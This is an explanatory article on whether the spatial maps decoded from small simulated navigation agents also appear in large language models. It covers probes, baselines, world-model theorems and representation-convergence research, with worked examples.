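# Do internal spatial maps found in small simulated agents also appear in large trained systems?

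## What an internal spatial map is and how researchers look for one

An internal spatial map is information in a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) about where things are relative to one another, in a form that could guide movement. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent without vision to cross houses that were new to it, then decoded rough floor plans from its memory. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk a text grid to a goal square. They decoded a blurred copy of the grid from the model's activations, but editing those activations mostly failed to change its moves.

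The blind agent is a tiny network trained only to navigate, while the language model is thousands of times larger and learned mostly from text. It is harder to tell whether they have the same kind of internal representation than pictures of decoded maps suggest, largely because of the terms and measurement methods researchers use.

### Maps, routes and rules

The phrase "cognitive map" comes from animal psychology. Edward Tolman used it in a 1948 article, where he argued that rats in mazes learn something like a layout and not only a sequence of turns. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined it more narrowly in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. As Wijmans and colleagues summarise that definition, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting point without information about where it starts, and the map belongs to a specific mechanism in the hippocampus,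 a structure deep in the brain. Other authors use the phrase without those conditions, and researchers still argue about the broader usage.

The definition at the top of this section is one of the broad ones. It doesn't require any particular kind of cell, and a map that "could guide movement" can count even if nothing uses it that way. But the map must represent relations between places, so a network whose activations held only its own current coordinates would not have one.

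Agents can often navigate well without a map. Some use a reactive rule, which ties the present input to an action. In the "Bug" algorithms of robotics, for example, a robot heads for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows it until the way is clear. It needs to know the direction of the goal but not the layout of the building. Others use a remembered route, a stored series of moves that works only between one start and one goal. When Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents learned near-shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The researchers interpreted this as memorisation of paths, which is plausible, although an agent with a stored map of the first house would fail just as badly in a new one.

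Shortcuts are a better way to tell a map from a stored route. A stored route would not let an agent cross ground it has never covered to reach a goal on the other side. Animal researchers have long relied on this kind of behaviour, and people who study neural networks can also look inside the network.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Where they look depends on the architecture. A recurrent network, such as the blind agent's LSTM (long short-term memory, a standard design), carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next:

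$$(h_t, c_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_t, (h_{t-1}, c_{t-1}))$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and the pair $(h_t, c_t)$ is the hidden state. The network computes the new hidden state from the new observation and the previous hidden state, and it has no other memory. Anything the agent remembers about a corridor it left 300 steps ago must therefore be stored in the hidden state, a vector with 3,072 entries in the blind agent.

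A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such bottleneck. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, and attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at a given token and layer is the residual stream at that point. Because a transformer can draw on the whole prompt again at each layer, it doesn't have to store a layout in one vector. Researchers therefore have to choose a token and a layer to examine, and failing to find a map there is only weak evidence that the others lack one.

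### A probe, worked through

The usual instrument is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's frozen activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used a standard linear kind, ridge regression, to look for latitude and longitude in the language model Llama-2:

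$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one place, and the same row of $Y$ holds that place's true coordinates. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the second penalty.

This example uses an invented network with two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and an invented town. Coordinates are in kilometres east and north of the town's centre. The probe is trained on four places, and three others are held out of training.

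| Place | Activations | True position | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station (training) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| Church (training) | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | |
| School (training) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | |
| Mill (training) | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | |
| Library (held out) | (2, 1) | (5, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Harbour (held out) | (−1, 2) | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| Museum (held out) | (−1, −3) | (−5, −5) | (−4, −4) |

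With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives east $= 1.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ and north $= -0.8a_1 + 1.6a_2$. Applying these equations to the held-out activations gives the last column. Each predicted place is in the right direction from the centre but a little too close to it, because the penalty shrank the weights (without it, they would be 2 and 1 instead of 1.6 and 0.8).

In a toy example this small, the penalty only does harm. But Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 activations per token, and with that many weights to adjust, an unpenalised probe could fit a few thousand places perfectly even if their coordinates were random. This is also why researchers judge the probe only on places held out from the fitting.

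### Scoring a decoded map

For coordinates, the usual score is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for a baseline that always guesses the average position. In the invented town, the score for both coordinates is $1 - 2/50 = 0.96$. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the baseline scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

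Researchers score decoded grids with other measures. Cell accuracy is the share of cells whose type (wall, open floor, goal and so on) the probe gets right. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is calculated for a single type, usually free space. For free space, it is the number of cells that are free in both the decoded and the true map, divided by the number that are free in at least one.

Suppose a floor plan of 100 cells has 20 free ones. A decoder that answers "blocked" everywhere has 80% cell accuracy and an IoU of zero. Another decoder marks 20 cells as free and gets half of them right. Its cell accuracy is also 80%, but its IoU is 10/30, or 33%.

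The choice of measure can reverse a finding. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated their decoding on agents with a depth camera, the trained network scored lower than a network with random weights on IoU (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on accuracy averaged equally over free and blocked cells (61.8% against 53.1%). It therefore makes no sense to rank this literature's headline numbers against each other. An $R^2$ of 0.91 for places in the largest Llama-2, a cell accuracy of 75.7% for the language model on its grid and an IoU of 32.5% for the blind agent are on three different scales, each with its own baseline.

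### Baselines and control tasks

To find that floor, researchers run the same probe on something that should not contain a learned map, such as the same network with random weights. The probe's score on this random network is called the untrained baseline. It is often surprisingly high, because random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe can partly undo the scrambling.

Probes can score nearly the same on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports probes on a network that generates molecules. An untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property, and on the main one, drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had changed it, but the probes did not detect the change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025)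 argues for making this comparison routine, because many effects that look large compared with chance look small compared with a randomised network.

The input baseline trains the probe directly on the raw inputs, without the network. It is important for spatial claims because the inputs may already contain the spatial information. The blind agent receives its position and heading at every step, so it doesn't need to do path integration (keeping track of position by adding up its own movements). Decoding its current position from its hidden state would therefore be almost no evidence of an internal map. Decoding a floor plan is a harder test, but the agent's past positions still reveal part of it, since every spot the agent has stood on is free space. In the grid experiment, the prompt contains the entire map.

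For language models, the raw input is a string of letters, and a useful stand-in is a static word vector, a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the coordinates of places worldwide from such vectors and reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2's activations. The activations' advantage should therefore be measured from about 0.5, not from zero. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found no such advantage when it tested a vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, on spatial relations in captions. A probe on the caption's words, ignoring their order, beat the probes on the model's activations at every layer.

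A probe can also learn to compute a map that the agent doesn't have. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task if the activations preserve the input. For example, a hidden state might store only the agent's last hundred moves, including turns. A probe with hidden layers of its own could learn to add them up and output a position, but the map would exist only in the probe.

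Even a linear probe can get a map's geometry from its training labels rather than from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model represented only which country a place is in, a linear probe could assign each country its latitude and longitude and draw a decent world map.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task, which keeps the inputs and replaces the true labels with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could therefore have memorised nearly everything it got right, even though the two were about equally accurate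 on real tags.

This control can be applied to maps, but only with care, because it relies on the same words appearing in training and testing. If the test places are all new, memorising doesn't help, and a probe trained on random labels will score at chance however powerful it is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related objection that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. The control would not detect a probe that works out positions by a rule.

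Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning, which shows whether a probe detects anything beyond position. The spatial equivalent would be to shuffle coordinates among places in the same country. If the score barely dropped, the probe was mostly detecting which country a place is in, rather than where it is within that country.

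### Four things "generalise" can mean

The claim that maps generalise from small agents to large systems could mean that large systems also contain maps, that their maps have the same format, that they use them in the same way, or that the maps arise in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

Presence is the least demanding, requiring only that a probe recover spatial information from the large system and score clearly above the baselines.

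For two systems to share a format, they should also hold the information in the same kind of coordinates, either allocentric (based on the environment) or egocentric (based on the agent's own position and heading), and the same kind of probe should be able to read it. Probe results already differ between systems. Linear probes do almost as well as more powerful ones on Llama-2's places, whereas on the grid Arghal and colleagues got 39.1% cell accuracy from a linear probe and 75.7% from one with a hidden layer. A match in format would not prove much by itself either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that even untrained vision networks share structure with one another far above chance, apparently because they process the same images.

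Whether a system uses a spatial map is a causal question that no probe score can settle, so researchers test it with an intervention. They deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as the supposed map predicts. One common form is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.

A map's origin is the reason it developed. Wijmans and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution. Vertebrates and jellyfish evolved eyes separately, which suggests that eyes meet a common need, and maps may likewise be a natural solution to navigation. A language model that picked up geography from text about cities would have a map for some other reason. To support a common origin, researchers would have to vary the supposed cause, such as how much a task depends on memory, and find that maps appear and disappear with it in both small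 agents and large systems.

### What changes between small and large

"Small" and "large" sound like two ends of one scale. The systems in question differ in much more than size.

| System | Parameters | Training | Input when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent (Wijmans and colleagues) | About 5.6 million, counting from its layer sizes | Reward for progress towards a goal, over about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes | Goal, position and heading at each step |
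| Llama-2 (Gurnee and Tegmark) | 7 to 70 billion | Predicting the next token in 2 trillion tokens of text | The name of a place |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) | About 20 billion | Predicting text, then further training in reasoning | The whole grid, one token per cell |

Any difference between the first row and the others could come from the parameter count, the breadth of the data, the training objective or, less obviously, the richness of the observations. The blind agent works under partial observability, sensing only a small part of its surroundings at each step. It must remember the rest, and without memory its success rate drops to nearly zero. GPT-OSS-20B is given the full grid, so it doesn't need to remember any of it. Arghal and colleagues chose to show the full grid partly because language-model agents, including frontier ones, did poorly on grids they could see only in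 part.

It is hard to vary size alone, even within one kind of system. Gurnee and Tegmark found that larger language models gave better coordinates, but they suspect that the large gap between Llama-2 and Pythia, an older family, arose because Llama-2 was trained on more text (2 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia). Among the small agents, maps were harder to decode from those with a depth camera than from the blind ones, even though the camera gave them strictly more information.

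## Theoretical reasons to expect maps at any scale, and their limits

If every competent agent must contain a model of its environment, then competent navigators with five million and twenty billion parameters must both have one, whatever their other differences. Several theorems prove something close to this, and some researchers separately argue that large models represent things more similarly as they grow. Both arguments give some reason to expect spatial information in large systems, but less reason to expect anything like the floor plans decoded from small agents.

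### The good regulator theorem

The oldest version of the argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a regulator, which keeps a system in some desired condition, must be isomorphic with that system if it is as successful and as simple as possible. Isomorphic means that the two share a structure.

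A standard criticism of Conant and Ashby's theorem is that it proves much less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem is about policies, the rules by which agents choose actions. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then count that policy as the model.

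But the policy could be the same action everywhere. If an agent in a corridor should always end up at the east end, "go east" is deterministic and works perfectly, yet it contains nothing about the corridor's length or what lies along it. In *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. Virgo and colleagues still think an intuition similar to the theorem's can survive in another form. The original theorem doesn't support any of the four senses of "generalise".

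### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result for an environment with a finite number of states, where some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The environment's rules never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it sees the full state at every step. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position and heading.

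The agent's policy takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem requires the agent to be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

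A "world model" here is a table of the probabilities that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The table is extracted by offering the agent either-or goals and watching its first move.

Suppose the door from the hall to the kitchen sticks, and a push gets the robot through 70% of the time. The experimenter sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then get through the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then get through more than $k$ times. It can't do both, so a perfect agent picks whichever is likelier:

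| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The switch comes at $k = 7$, so the experimenter estimates the door's probability as 7/10 without looking inside the agent. The experimenter fills in the whole table by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

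An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but the error has a limit. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition, then

$$\text{error in the estimate of } p \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Fifty pushes give a depth of 101, because each push adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for the sticky door is about 0.07, so the estimate must fall between 0.63 and 0.77. The error is zero when a transition always or never happens. This case is the important one for maps, because a wall blocks every attempt to walk through it. In a building with no sticky doors, the recovered table would show exactly which places connect to which.

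Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This result depends heavily on the choice of goals. Each goal in effect tests whether the agent knows a particular probability, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that does well on all of them encodes those probabilities somewhere. The proof needs only a small family of these goals, but an agent doing ordinary navigation may never face them.

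The theorem also has an exception for agents that only ever have to reach their goal on the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's optimal policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Neither result covers the blind agent's task of reaching a single target. The task takes many steps, so the exception doesn't apply. But "eventually reach this point" is a goal of depth 1, for which the bound gives no information. The theorem therefore implies nothing about this small agent, even though floor plans were decoded from it.

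An earlier theorem covers changes to the environment instead of new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which records what influences what. For a navigator, the changes might include blocked corridors and moved walls. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment, because a transition table may not determine which of two variables influences the other.

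Both theorems support the presence of maps, in the sense that a competent agent must have the information in some form. They also suggest a common origin, since the same demands would produce a model in a network of any size. They give no reason to expect a shared format. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### From a theorem to a probe

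Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activations must encode the world model too, because its policy is a function of them. But this holds only for the activations taken together across the many separate questions used to extract the model. Each answer is a single choice between left and right, so while the agent decides about the kitchen door, its activations don't have to hold anything about the bathroom. The rest of the world model can stay in the weights until a goal requires it. A probe that reads the activations at one moment could therefore find no map in an agent that meets every condition of the theorem.

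Even if the whole table appeared in the activations at once, it could be spread over several layers or be readable only with a nonlinear probe. It also might not resemble a floor plan, because a list of which rooms adjoin which can predict the result of every move between rooms without containing any coordinates.

Conversely, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered where places are, whereas the theorem concerns what happens after an action. Richens and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and accept that probing may find knowledge their method misses, for instance in an agent that knows its surroundings but plans badly.

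The theorem also assumes full observability, which removes the need for memory. In the proof, after the opening choice, an optimal agent's moves depend only on its current state, so the theorem can't explain why a recurrent network would store a map in its hidden state. An agent that sees more has less to store, which may also help explain why maps were harder to decode from agents with a depth camera.

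### Agents that see only part of their surroundings

Richens and colleagues left partial observability open, and two papers from 2026 take it up. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the environment. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided $\delta$ is below one half. (An agent that only has to do half as well as a perfect one could toss a coin for every question, and its choices would reveal nothing.)

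The proof is odd, though, because its optimal agent makes one intelligent choice, between left and right, and then wanders at random. The goals have no deadline, so the agent eventually reaches the door and pushes it the required number of times by chance. The theorem therefore holds even in a building where every room looks identical and the agent never knows where it is.

Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The result does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of where it is. In the building with identical rooms, an agent could then be optimal while knowing nothing about the layout. The result extends the theorem, but it gives little reason to expect a map in memory, because an agent that is permanently lost can satisfy it.

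*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer with a result about memory itself. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two corridors look the same from the entrance, and three steps forward lead to a wall with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. An agent that remembers how it got there can win 90% of its bets in either corridor. If its memory is identical in both, it must bet the same way each time, and it wins only half of its bets on average. Its regret, the shortfall relative to the best possible agent, is $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or 44%.

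The general version is

$$\text{average regret} \ge q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $q$ is the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, and $\gamma$ is the minimum distance of the two probabilities from one half. In the corridors $q = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, which again gives 44%. An agent with low regret can't merge many such histories.

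This theorem is the best theoretical support for maps in the memory of agents like the blind one. It supports the presence of maps and a common origin for them. It also supports a modest form of use, because the agent uses its memory to bet, so the distinctions stored there must change its bets. But the theorem only requires distinctions that the tests reward. An agent that bets only on walls three steps ahead doesn't need a map of the whole building. By the same reasoning, predicting text should require spatial distinctions only where the next word depends on them.

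Nayebi also proves that if two agents approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, then their memories agree up to an invertible recoding. Each memory can be translated into the other without loss, but the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, one agent might store a floor plan and the other a scrambled version that no linear probe could read. The condition on what agents remember also seems to rule out language models, which store a great deal that no navigation test requires.

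### Do large models converge on the same representations?

The Platonic representation hypothesis gives a more direct reason to expect a shared format, and it rests on measurements of trained models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) surveyed evidence that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different types of data. As vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

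If that is right, the representations that models share should include spatial relations. The hypothesis predicts that large models will resemble each other as they become more capable, but it gives little reason to expect them to resemble a tiny network trained only to cross houses. The evidence also comes mainly from models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions.

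The evidence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counts how many appear on both lists. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items. The first method can find a close match even when the overall layouts differ. For example, if someone cut a map of Europe into countries and rearranged the pieces, most towns would keep their nearest neighbours, but the map would no longer show how far Lisbon is from Warsaw.

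The main challenge to the hypothesis is that large models may agree only in the first, local way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that model size and combining scores across layers can both inflate similarity. Suppose researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the larger models have more chances of a high score by luck.

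Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with scores from shuffled data. The rise in CKA with model size then largely disappeared, while the rise in neighbour agreement remained. Even among neighbours, the models matched in which items were close but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret.

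Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the trend in CKA can vanish because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, so large-scale convergence remains an open question. They don't think the original evidence establishes convergence either. They arrange the criteria for agreement in a hierarchy, with the hypothesis's claim at the top and neighbour overlap, its main evidence, near the bottom. They also find that training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. The blind agent and a language model differ in both, which is a reason to doubt that they converge.

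Some researchers are more confident that models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to. For spatial maps, the safest reading is that large models share some local structure. This modestly supports the claim that large models have spatial maps, and partially supports the claim that those maps share a format.

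Similarity between models is weaker evidence about the origin of their maps, since two language models could represent geography in similar ways just because the same words appear together in their training text. Like probe scores, similarity scores can't establish that a model uses a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and calls for studies of what representations do when a system performs a task.

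## Maps decoded from small navigation agents

The theorems do not establish whether a network trained only to reach a goal will store a map, so researchers have had to train such networks and check. Wijmans and colleagues found the best evidence that such a network can store one, in an agent that cannot see. In an appendix to the same paper, they report finding no convincing map in an agent with a depth camera.

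### Crossing a house without sight

Wijmans and colleagues gave their agent almost no senses, to rule out the landmarks, stars and smells that animals can use to find their way. The agent is a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide, in a scanned copy of a real house. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It receives the coordinates of the goal, its own position and heading relative to its starting point, its previous action, and a signal when it is within half a metre of the goal. It receives no signal when it hits a wall.

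In each test the agent had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of a goal up to 30 metres away. It succeeded in 95.1% of 1,008 tests across 18 houses it had never entered.

Its paths were longer than necessary. The usual measure of path efficiency is success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeds in test $i$ and 0 if it fails, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $l_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that travels 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 62.5% on that test.

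| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with perfect advice | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agent took more efficient paths than the Bug algorithm, the wall-following rule described earlier. In this version, the researchers gave the algorithm the direction to turn at each wall, which the agent didn't have. Like the algorithm, the agent spent most of its time near walls. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent follows walls because it can only find them by bumping into them. A better reactive rule might also beat the Bug algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent has a map.

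### How far back the memory goes

The agent has no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position barely changes. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe that detected collisions from the hidden state with 98% accuracy on new data. Using only ten of the 3,072 activations still gave 96% accuracy.

The baseline for the collision probe's scores was a coin toss, at 50%, rather than an untrained network, so it's hard to tell how much of the score comes from learning. The agent also needs only its last action and two consecutive positions to detect a collision. The probe is therefore evidence that the agent detects collisions, which could help it build a map, but not that it has one.

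To find out how far back the agent's memory goes, the researchers cleared its hidden state at every step and rebuilt it from only the last $k$ observations. The agent's performance improved as $k$ increased, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

The agent in this test had not been trained with a shortened memory, so the unfamiliar limit itself could have hurt its performance. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained new agents with short memories from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even agents with a memory of 256 steps, the longest they could feasibly train, did not match the agent with unlimited memory.

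The agent therefore uses information from hundreds of steps ago. That information could be a layout or something simpler, such as which ways around an obstacle it has already tried.

### The memory transplant

To find out what the memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues gave it to another agent. The experiment has four steps:

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a target T in a house that is new to it.
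2. The researchers copy its hidden state at the end of the trip.
3. They put a second blind agent at S, facing the way the first agent faced when it finished, and give it the copied hidden state instead of an empty one.
4. The second agent travels to T.

The second agent has the same architecture as the first but its own weights. Wijmans and colleagues trained it with the same reward, starting every episode with a memory from the first agent, and then tested it in new houses. This training did not change the first agent, so the first agent's memory could not adapt to suit the second.

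The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first and 84% for the best sighted agents the researchers knew of.

But the 22-point gap overstates the value of the memory. Wijmans and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path. The agent with the first agent's memory beat both controls by 13 points on path efficiency and 4 points on success.

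The remaining 9 points must come from something other than the memory, and part of the difference comes from the scoring. The second agent can only repeat a trip that the first one finished, so its score leaves out the 5% of tests that the first agent failed. Those failures count as zeros in the first agent's 62.9% efficiency, which would be about 66% without them.

A gain of 13 points is still large, and having position as an input can't alone explain it, because the untrained network received the same positions along the same path. However, an LSTM with random weights tends to lose old inputs quickly, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat. A stricter control would have given the second agent the raw list of positions on the first agent's path.

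### A map or a tidied route?

The second agent did equally well in the opposite direction, from T to S, so a recording of the first agent's moves could not explain the result. The second agent also skipped many of the first agent's detours. The researchers checked 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62% of them. Detours averaged 101 steps, so skipping them saves a lot of travel.

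A simplified record of the route could explain both findings, though. The second agent always has access to its position, so it could follow a list of waypoints in either direction. Such a list would count as a map under the broad definition used here, because it relates places to one another, but it would cover only a narrow strip of the house.

The second agent crossed ground the first had never covered, which is better evidence for a fuller map. Wijmans and colleagues compared the two agents' paths in episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average. The second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way to T, and 0.55 metres away on the way back to S. The researchers conclude that the memory includes inferences about unexplored space, for example that the agent can cut diagonally across a room instead of following two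 of its walls.

These are short distances for an agent that moves 0.25 metres at a time. An agent with an empty memory would also stray from the old path by finding its own way, so the measurement is persuasive only together with the gain in efficiency. It is better evidence that the second agent cuts corners than that it finds new routes through the house.

In another version of the experiment, Wijmans and colleagues did not give the second agent its position and heading. It had only the transplanted memory and its own previous action, so it had to rely on path integration. It could still often complete trips of up to five metres. Trips back to S were easier, partly because the agent could make progress by turning around and going straight.

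The transplant has the same limitation as a probe. The second agent learned to read these memories during its own training, so its success shows that they contain useful information, but not that the first agent uses that information in the same way. The experiment with shortened memory shows that the first agent uses old information, but does not identify what that information is.

### Decoding the floor plan

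Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder with several layers to turn the agent's final hidden state into a floor plan, an overhead grid of 96 by 96 cells, each either free or blocked. The decoder had to predict only cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. In new houses, the decoded plans had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from an untrained network.

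If the decoded and true free areas were the same size, an IoU of 32.5% would mean that about half of the decoded free cells were right, and an IoU of 12.5% would mean that about a fifth were. The decoded plans are therefore rough, but training clearly improved them.

The agent receives its position as an input, so only the decoded layout is informative here. No input contains the walls, so the agent has to infer them from where it can and cannot move. The decoder often drew more than the free space along the agent's path. For example, when the agent had travelled along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor.

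The parallel wall may reflect the decoder's training more than the agent's representation of the corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predicting unvisited places also takes general knowledge of how houses look. The decoder could have learned this from the many real floor plans it was trained on.

The memory also depends on the goal. A separate decoder recovered where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for hidden states from unrelated trips. Its errors were larger for places on a detour, which suggests that the agent keeps less information about places that did not help it reach the goal.

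This may be an efficient way to use a limited memory, but it makes the map less general. An agent with a cognitive map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense could head for any destination, but Wijmans and colleagues tested the transplanted memory only on trips between the original start and target. A natural next experiment would send the second agent to a third place, such as the end of a detour.

### Agents with a depth camera

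Wijmans and colleagues then studied an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. This agent already took nearly perfect paths, leaving a second agent almost no room to improve, so they could not repeat the transplant, but they could still try to decode floor plans.

The trained network did worse than an untrained one on IoU but better on accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells. The researchers conclude that this is not convincing evidence either way. The sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as which rooms connect to which, and use its camera to fill in the details when it gets there.

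This result deserves as much weight as the one from the blind agent. The two agents do nearly the same task, and the sighted one does it more efficiently. If a network needed a map to navigate well, the sighted agent should have one too.

To explain the difference, Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning settles on an easy solution whenever one exists, so an agent develops a map only when nothing simpler works. An agent that can see a doorway can often head for it, but a blind agent has to remember where it has been. This fits the theoretical point that an agent needs to store only what it can't observe again.

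The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the camera's effect, because the two agents differed in other ways. The sighted agent was an existing model with a large image-processing network, trained on only one of the two collections of houses that the blind agent used. The agents were also tested in different houses. Even the untrained baseline rose from 12.5% for the blind agent to 42.9% for the sighted one. Random weights can pass on part of a depth image, which already contains some of the layout.

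A better test would be to train agents with the same network, houses and reward, varying only the camera's range, from several metres down to a few centimetres. If the conjecture is right, floor plans should become easier to decode as the range shrinks, relative to an untrained network with the same camera.

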